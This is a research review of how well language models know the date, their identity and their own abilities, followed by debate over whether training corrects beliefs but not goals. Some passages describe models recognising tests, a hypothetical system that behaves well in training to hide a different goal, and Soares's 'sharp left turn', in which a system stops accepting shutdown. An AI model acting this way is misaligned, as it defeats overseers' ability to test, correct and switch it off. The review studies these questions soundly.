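| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |

The average error was 0.85 years. An older method, which looks for the date of the text that a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Eight of the nine errors in the table put the date too early, probably because people write about a year in the past tense mostly after it is over, so a collection that ends in December 2023 contains little text looking back on 2022 or 2023.

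The implied year forms during pre-training and follows the data closely. OLMo 2 is pre-trained in two stages on different collections of text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each collection used each verb form directly after phrases like "In 2019 there". The counts alone implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Years and verbs constantly appear together in ordinary text, so training strongly favours learning the link between them.

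The smaller OLMo 2 model gave a consistent year only after pre-training. At the end of pre-training, its answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts, and its most likely answer had a probability of only about 6%. After training on sample instructions and responses, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated this training with altered data. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added a fixed amount to all four-digit numbers, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount. Learning to follow instructions had made the model's answers consistent with each other, and the years in the examples determined which year it gave.

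The models' knowledge of events suggested yet another date. The team asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. Before post-training, the OLMo 2 models gave an answer that was current for 2023 only 4% of the time, and an older answer that had once been correct 81% of the time. Older winners and hosts have had more time to accumulate mentions, which may be why the models gave them more often.

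### Telling a model what year it is

If a model had one internal record of the date, changing that record should change both the implied and the stated year. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on examples with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023. They then put each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, while the implied year matched it in six cases (1.7%) and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

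They also tried training on data with shifted years and directly editing a small part of the model's parameters. The table lists the stated year followed by the implied year for three of their targets.

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988, 2022 | 2041, 2024 | 2223, 2023 |
| Training on shifted years | 1988, 2020 | 2041, 2040 | 2223, 2022 |
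| Editing the stated year | 1988, 2023 | 2041, 2020 | 2223, 2020 |
| Editing the implied year | 2023, 1988 | 2023, 2041 | 2022, 2223 |

Editing either year left the other almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the model stored them separately. The team's analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity also supports this. A single direction in that activity controlled the choice of tense, as with the hidden order of tokens in the comparison task. The team found no common mechanism for the stated year. Different parts of the network mattered for the prompts "Current year:" and "What is the date today?".

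A model whose prompt gives the year as 2041 can answer "2041" when asked the year and still write about 2030 as the future. A belief about the date should show up in both the answer and the writing, so it is misleading to say that such a model has a single belief about the date.

The 1.7% figure probably overstates the practical problem, because most of the 351 years were decades away from any date on which people would use the model. When the prompt gave 2029, six years after the training data ended, the model got both the stated and the implied year right. Results for newer models varied widely. With the year in the prompt, Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters always stated it correctly, but the smaller model implied the right year in 0.6% of cases and the larger in 53%. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored lower on the implied year than the 4-billion-parameter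 one.

### When a model disputes the date

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a well-known example from November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was testing Google's Gemini 3 before its release. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trying to trick it. Once connected to the internet, it accepted the date and apologised.

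The pre-training text could not have shown the model that 2025 had arrived, but the model could have inferred that it probably had. Companies release models some time after the training data ends, and people go on using them for months or years. A model that applied this knowledge to itself would infer that the present is probably later than the events in its training data.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a date it has data for as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana model in September 2025 about world events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented training data ran to June 2025. A model that has the date wrong can therefore fail to use facts it may have learned.

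### Which model is answering

Models are better at naming their family than their exact version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. In one of the six errors, o4-mini identified itself as Claude Instant. Models without reasoning were less reliable. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were both easier to confuse about whether they were Claude than about whether they were the other model.

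A model can probably learn its family name more easily than its exact version name because the family name stays the same across versions and appears in text about its predecessors. The version name is newer and may not appear in the training data.

It can also be unclear how a model should answer when asked which model it is. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, recounts a conversation in which ChatGPT's voice mode told the user that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to more powerful models but hadn't done so here. The same claim could be true at other times, when GPT-6 was answering. A model can't learn from its pre-training text which product its developers will later build around it, so the developers would have to tell it.

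### Testing self-knowledge

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions about what a model is and its circumstances. In some, the model chooses which of two plans would be more practical for it to carry out, such as persuading somebody by sending thoughtful replies or by relying on its beauty. In others, it has to pick out text it wrote, or judge whether a passage comes from a test or from ordinary use.

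*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines some of these questions with others in a test of 14,381 items covering 15 abilities. The researchers gave it to 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and gave a shorter version to 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored slightly higher overall than the average person. But even the lowest-scoring of the three groups of people beat the median model by 51% in what the researchers call self-awareness.

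That gap is less informative than it looks. The human comparison covers only two of the four self-awareness tasks, because the other two made no sense for people. The first was recognising one's own writing, where the researchers set the human score at 100% after a pilot test. The second asked participants whether they knew how to solve a problem they had just answered. One of the tasks given only to models tested whether a model gave the same answer each time to questions such as what its favourite ice cream is. Consistent answers don't show that a model knows anything about itself, since it has no favourite for them to match.

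*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that also found models have little consistent ability to recognise their own writing, although they can report on some of their own internal states with some accuracy.

In Li and colleagues' study, the median model beat the human groups only at judging whether a text came from testing, deployment or another stage. The task may suit models because the evidence is in the text they are given. Published test questions have a recognisable style, and the web contains many of them, so a model can learn to tell a test from a real request as it learns to tell a recipe from a contract. A model can work out this self-locating information from general information and its input, but it often can't work out the date or its own version that way.

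But recognising a test is only useful if a model also recognises when it isn't in one. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong from November 2025, describes using the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model decided to treat the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. The events were real but later than its training data, and the texts about 2025 that it had trained on would mostly have been forecasts and stories. The mistake about the date had led to a mistake about what kind of situation the model was in. (This was one writer's experience with one model, though the post describes most of its experiments as easy to repeat.)

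### Predicting their own successes

Carlsmith's butler would need to know, among other things, what it can do. This involves two separate skills, predicting how often it will succeed overall and telling the tasks it will manage from those it won't. The usual measure of the second skill is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task that it goes on to solve than to a randomly chosen task that it doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

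In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) measured both with unsolved problems in mathematics. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. Thirteen turned out to be unsuitable, for instance because somebody had already solved them. The model then worked on all the problems until the start of September, with access to published research and calculation software.

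| Model's estimate | Problems | Average estimate | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine of the 87 remaining problems (10.3%), with proofs that a computer checked. Its average estimate was 61.7%, which implied that it would solve about 54. It was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 24% of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7% of the rest. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising way of simplifying a problem as a complete proof. The one problem that it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

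The study's design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model chose problems that it expected to solve, so the sample included many on which it had overestimated its chances and left out those it wrongly thought were too hard. Any forecaster who picked cases this way would show the same bias. Research mathematicians might not do much better, but the study didn't test any.

However, tests on more ordinary tasks also find overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident during tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their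 estimates, so their poor decisions came from overconfident estimates.

Finishing a task doesn't necessarily help a model judge whether it succeeded. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded after completing its work, but its true success rate was 22%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models chose whether to answer or delegate each of 490 maths questions, instead of stating probabilities. Every model chose to answer more questions than it could solve, and some chose to answer nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence, because a model might reasonably attempt a question it has only a 40% chance of getting right.

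Newer models don't all misjudge their own results in the same direction. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results on a programming test by an average of 20 percentage points, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its results. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its results, typically by more than 10 points. But on one task, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed that they had scored around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

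### Training a model on itself

Pre-training gives a model no practice at predicting its own results, because the text it has to predict is about other people's successes and failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests the effect of providing that practice. Before this training, an agent's estimates of its chance of success, made after its first action, were close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.56. When the agent gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample, it estimated exactly 50% on each of 64 tasks. Training on the actual outcomes raised the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the method. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it could do, but it still couldn't tell whether its first action on a given task had been a good one.

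Direct training can teach a model about its internal workings, which ordinary training never requires it to describe. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) worked with models that contain many small subnetworks called experts, a few of which process each token. He asked the models questions such as "Which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word 'cat'?" In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would rarely be right. The model also couldn't learn the answer from web text, because the choice of expert depends on the model's own parameters.

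Geiping recorded which expert a model used and trained the model to name it, updating the recorded answers as training changed the parameters. The models learned to answer many such questions, and could also answer questions about parts of a conversation further back than those asked about in training. They couldn't learn some things, such as what share of the total weight went to the leading expert. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding differences decided between them, a model could usually name one of the two, but its choice between them was a guess.

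The training had small effects on other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the main model made fewer claims that would only be true of a human, such as that it could scratch somebody's head. It also did slightly better on questions about how it would respond to hypothetical sentences, and may have become a little better at recognising tests. Geiping had not trained it on any of these questions, so a model may gain some self-knowledge from learning other facts about itself, though much less than from direct training.

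## How far training pushes beliefs towards the truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that training corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. This is item 21 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI that MIRI published in 2022. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. A faulty way of forming beliefs leads to worse predictions, which raise the loss, and the next training steps repair the fault. A goal isn't a prediction, so no fact about the world can show it to be wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour will.

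Most debate about this passage concerns goals. The half about beliefs has received less scrutiny, although it too depends on conditions that often don't hold.

### What has to be true for reality to hit back

Training corrects a false belief in the way Yudkowsky describes only if:

1. the belief leads to a wrong prediction;
2. the model makes that prediction during training;
3. the mistake costs enough, compared with everything else the model could improve, to change the parameters for good;
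4. the change improves the model's reasoning in general and doesn't just patch one answer.

Yudkowsky relies on the last condition, though he doesn't set the argument out like this. He expects the fix for a faulty way of forming beliefs to be simple and to fit with the rest of the system's predictive machinery, but he expects that training a system, in a toy setting, not to turn on its developers would produce only incoherent local patches.

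A common belief meets all these conditions. A model that placed Paris in Germany would mispredict text about trains, elections and restaurants many thousands of times, and correcting that one belief would improve all those predictions.

Getting a rare fact wrong often adds too little to the loss for training to store the fact in the model's parameters, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies. Learning one person's birthday also doesn't help the model predict anyone else's.

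The loss penalises wrong predictions only in situations that the training data contains. A wrong or incomplete theory can also predict the training data well. For example, networks have learned to predict how planetary orbits continue without learning Newton's law.

Training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge of itself. Pre-training text describes other systems, so it hardly tests what a model believes about itself. Post-training tests some of these beliefs, but correcting one can leave related ones mostly unchanged. When researchers changed the year that an OLMo 2 model stated, the year implied by its choice of tense hardly changed.

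Even a frequent mistake may add little to the loss if a shortcut already gives the right answer most of the time. A model that gives yes and no equal probability has a loss of 1 bit on a yes-or-no question. If a shortcut is right 95% of the time and the model gives its answer 95% probability, the average loss falls to 0.29 bits. Learning how things really work can then remove at most the remaining 0.29 bits, and it may take far more capacity than the shortcut did.

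What hits back in pre-training is also text and not the world itself, so a model can lower its loss by repeating a common mistake. Yudkowsky makes the same point about human feedback elsewhere in the list. People who rate a model's answers make systematic errors, and the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. (A capable model might still represent the truth alongside the error, since that would help it to predict careful writers as well as careless ones.)

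Yudkowsky's argument works best for systems like AlphaZero, which he mentions at the start of the list. It surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. If it misjudged a position, it lost games, and its own play kept producing the positions its beliefs were about. Few subjects provide this kind of feedback. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could afford a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeded would have to learn its skill from cheaper tasks. The argument therefore depends on how much general skill a system learns from those tasks.

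### Knowing how to find out

The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that a model doesn't need every fact if it is good at working things out. Almost every training example gives some practice at inference, whatever its subject. The frequency weighting that leaves rare facts poorly learned therefore favours general skills like inference, and getting better at inference, like learning a grammatical regularity, can reduce the loss far more than learning any one rare fact.

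Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes a similar case in an essay on why he expects abilities to generalise. He thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares this to arithmetic, where the same few laws apply whether people are pooling and sharing out apples or any other objects. Soares calls good reasoning an "attractor well", meaning that a system which has learned part of it tends to go on to learn the rest.

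Defenders of this view add that a fault in reasoning bad enough to cause errors in economics would probably cause errors in biochemistry too, so training has many chances to correct it. A developer who wanted a system to understand the world economy would only need to give it some basic knowledge and the ability to draw inferences and look for more information, rather than make it memorise a list of figures.

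Soares's main example is the human species, which reached the Moon even though evolution never selected people for designing rockets. This is good evidence that a general ability can produce accurate beliefs far outside the conditions that shaped it. But besides reasoning ability, people needed telescopes, records and centuries of experiments to form accurate beliefs about the Moon. For most of human history, nearly everything they believed about it was wrong.

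A model that lacks a fact can likewise make up for it only if the evidence is available. Search helps models most with rare facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found, but it can't supply a birthday that nobody has published. A model with no clock or internet connection also can't work out today's date by reasoning alone.

The model also needs some sign that it is ignorant or mistaken. Probabilities spread widely across possible answers can be one, but there may be no sign when the model relies on a shortcut or is confidently wrong, as Gemini 3 was about the year.

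Finally, the model needs an incentive to search. Searching takes time, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards an immediate guess. Developers can change this by training models on tasks where checking improves the score, but then the loss has to reward the habit of checking too.

A strong reasoner may well learn the limits of its own judgement, since a model that keeps finding its first guesses wrong has grounds to distrust them. So far, though, reasoning ability seems to have improved faster than self-knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could prove open conjectures in geometric analysis, which takes exceptional reasoning, but it greatly overestimated how many it would prove. The way it chose the problems probably exaggerated the gap.

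### The contrast with goals

Soares says the attractor well has a free parameter, which is whatever the system is trying to achieve. Better reasoning makes the system more effective at pursuing that goal, but doesn't make the goal any better.

Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions, to let certain characters switch them off and to answer moral questions well. Then one of them begins to reason well far outside its training, a change that Soares calls the "sharp left turn". It can still use what it learned about avoiding wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but it loses its willingness to be switched off, because being switched off would get in the way of nearly any goal. Soares says he is summarising his position here more than arguing for it.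 His evidence is mostly the example of humans, who became far more capable but went on to invent contraception, against the "goal" of evolution.

One objection is that the asymmetry depends on the developers' choices, because they decide what the loss penalises. If half the training examples test whether a model behaves well, bad behaviour raises the loss just as a false belief does. The usual answer is that good behaviour doesn't reveal the goal behind it. Suppose a system's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but it believes it will get further by doing what its developers want for now. It will behave as well in training as a system that shares their goals, so both will get the same loss.

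That answer is sound, but it applies to beliefs as well. Yudkowsky writes that reality doesn't hit back at a goal that suits the loss on the cases tested but goes wrong on a wider range. The same is true of the function x + sin(πx), which matches the training data at every whole number but goes wrong between them. Training doesn't determine either beliefs or goals where there is no data. However, a system with the wrong function could later find evidence of its mistake by measuring the value at 2.5, whereas no measurement would show the system that loves pi that it ought to love something else.

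Alex Turner, who disputed Gwern's account of the game with the "win" button, has also criticised number 21. He denies that good behaviour has any special tendency to fail in new situations. Suppose developers want an AI to care about bananas, and it turns out to care about fruit in general. He argues that nothing has failed to generalise, because training had built a system that cared about fruit from the start. If training had made it care about bananas early on, it would have had a reason to steer its later training to keep caring about them. Turner doesn't regard this as an airtight argument for safety.

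He also thinks the comparison with evolution is given too much weight. People acquire their values during their own lives, through learning and reward in the brain. That process has happened billions of times and looks more like training a neural network than natural selection does.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, shows that part of this disagreement comes from different starting points. Optimists say that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in many kinds of situations, while pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation in the first place.

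Turner's more basic objection is to treating a loss function as a statement of what developers want. He compares it to a chisel, which shapes a system's thinking without containing a picture of the result. This comparison is useful for thinking about beliefs too, because developers can't train directly for an accurate world model. They train for something that usually goes with one, such as predicting the next word or the second half of a video, and then find out what the model has learned. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had learned a sense of direction and very little of a map.

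### What a system wants and what it knows

Training and an AI system's own goals influence its beliefs in different ways. Training changes the parameters according to the loss. The goals affect what the system does with the parameters it has, including what it looks up, which experiments it tries and what it writes down. People sometimes argue that an AI with long-term goals would have accurate beliefs because it would need them, but this argument confuses the two influences.

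A system can have very short-term goals and a rich world model. A model trained to predict only the next token still learns history, geography and chemistry. If developers then train it to please each user in a single conversation, it will probably keep most of what it learned. Richens and colleagues proved that a system pursuing only immediate results need not have learned a world model, but such a system can still inherit one from earlier training.

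Long-term goals don't add knowledge to a system's parameters that the loss never rewarded. A system planning to open a business in Boston would benefit from knowing the city's streets, but having the plan doesn't give it that knowledge. Similarly, the power-seeking system that Carlsmith imagines would benefit from knowing when training has ended, but it can't know this, however ambitious it is, if nothing in its training data or surroundings reveals it.

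Goals can still lead to knowledge indirectly. A system that plans years ahead has more reason to check the date than one that only has to finish a sentence. If developers train a system on long projects and reward the results, knowledge that helps with those projects lowers the loss, so training favours it. A system that could choose its own training data, or steer its training as Turner imagines, could add a missing fact to its own parameters, but only if it first noticed that the fact was missing and found a source for it.

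### Are models converging on reality?

Another argument for accurate beliefs starts from the observation that networks trained on quite different data often organise it in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that these networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from enough of either might recover the world behind them.

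Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could cause this. Fewer internal models can handle many tasks than can handle a few, so adding tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions. This tendency matters most in untested situations, where the data gives no guidance, because it could lead a network to the right answer if the truth is simple.

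They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of separate events. A network sees observations of these events and learns to tell pairs that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The best solution gives two observations, a and b, the similarity

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions therefore learn the same similarities.

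The proof concerns how often things occur together, so it doesn't cover things that never appear in the data. Real pictures and captions also don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

To measure convergence in real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. Scores were higher for better language models, but the highest were only about 0.16 out of 1, fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left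 to explain.

### How much of the convergence survives testing

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many measures give larger models higher scores even when there is no real similarity. This is partly because unrelated sets of numbers can look alike when a model describes each item with more numbers than there are items in the test. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

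To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items lost most of their trend. For CKA, the most popular of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. Better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but the researchers found no such agreement on how far apart the items are.

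*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends the somewhat broader claim that convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. The team joined up all the items in each model using the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links two models shared. This compares the overall structure without requiring any distances to match. After the same kind of correction, agreement on links still generally rose with ability. When the team also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, the trend flattened.

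*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the claim that vision and language models converge. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, both models may match one car to another simply because there are few cars. Among millions of pictures, the vision model's nearest match may be a car seen from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the share of nearest neighbours that matched fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for one vision-language pair, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

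When Koepke and colleagues instead looked at the nearest 1% of the collection, whatever its size, agreement between pictures and text held steady. The models share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer agreed more with vision models, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

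A score based on broad categories would hardly change if a model lost a million rare facts. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to hallucinate less as they converge on reality, but only if the training data is diverse enough and loses little information about the world. Web text is least likely to meet those conditions for rare facts.

### When agreement comes from ignorance

Models can also agree without being right. Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activity of language models on 800 problems in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The activity was more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897 by CKA) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

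These figures may be inflated, because each group had only about 200 problems and a model uses far more numbers than that to represent each problem. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated under these conditions. Untrained networks with random parameters even scored higher than trained ones. But the nearest-neighbour measure was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584), so the difference probably isn't an artefact of CKA.

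Stronger evidence comes from chemistry and materials science. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of which predict the behaviour of molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in their training data, more accurate models had internal representations more like the best model's, while weak models' representations differed from one another, much as Huh and colleagues would expect.

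The team then took models trained mainly on materials and tested them on large, complex molecules that were very different from anything in their training data. Nearly all of them did badly, and their representations became more alike overall because they left out much the same important information. Models with the same training data had been the most similar on familiar materials, but on these molecules similarity depended on architecture instead. The models had fallen back on their inductive biases, which led them to representations that were alike but poor.

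Unfamiliar inputs didn't always have this effect. A set of small molecules was also outside many of the models' training data, but the more accurate models again tended to represent the molecules much as the best model did. One model was accurate on these molecules but represented them quite differently, and it did much worse than the best model's family on a broader chemical test. Agreement with other good models may therefore be a useful sign that a model's knowledge will transfer, as long as there is separate evidence that those models are good.

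*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that to get from "these models share a statistical structure" to "these models are recovering reality", the convergence hypothesis needs an account of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another, which it doesn't yet have. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), even researchers who find the evidence for convergence overwhelming disagree about what the models are converging on.

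### Two claims that can both be true

Yudkowsky and Soares can defend the claim that training on a wide range of predictions strongly favours general skill at forming accurate beliefs, and that no similar pressure selects the goals developers want. The claim doesn't require all of a system's beliefs to be accurate. Soares remarks that humans outdo chimpanzees at an enormous variety of things without being especially orderly thinkers in any absolute sense. A system could likewise do impressive or dangerous things while holding many false beliefs.

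Sceptics can reasonably claim that training puts no direct pressure on beliefs that the training data never tests, and very little on those it rarely tests. General skill can make up for this, but only when the system has evidence, some reason to doubt itself and a motive to check. So we can't infer from a system's overall ability that it knows a particular fact, such as today's date, whether it is being tested or how likely its plan is to work. Anyone whose argument relies on the system knowing one of these has to explain how it would have found out.
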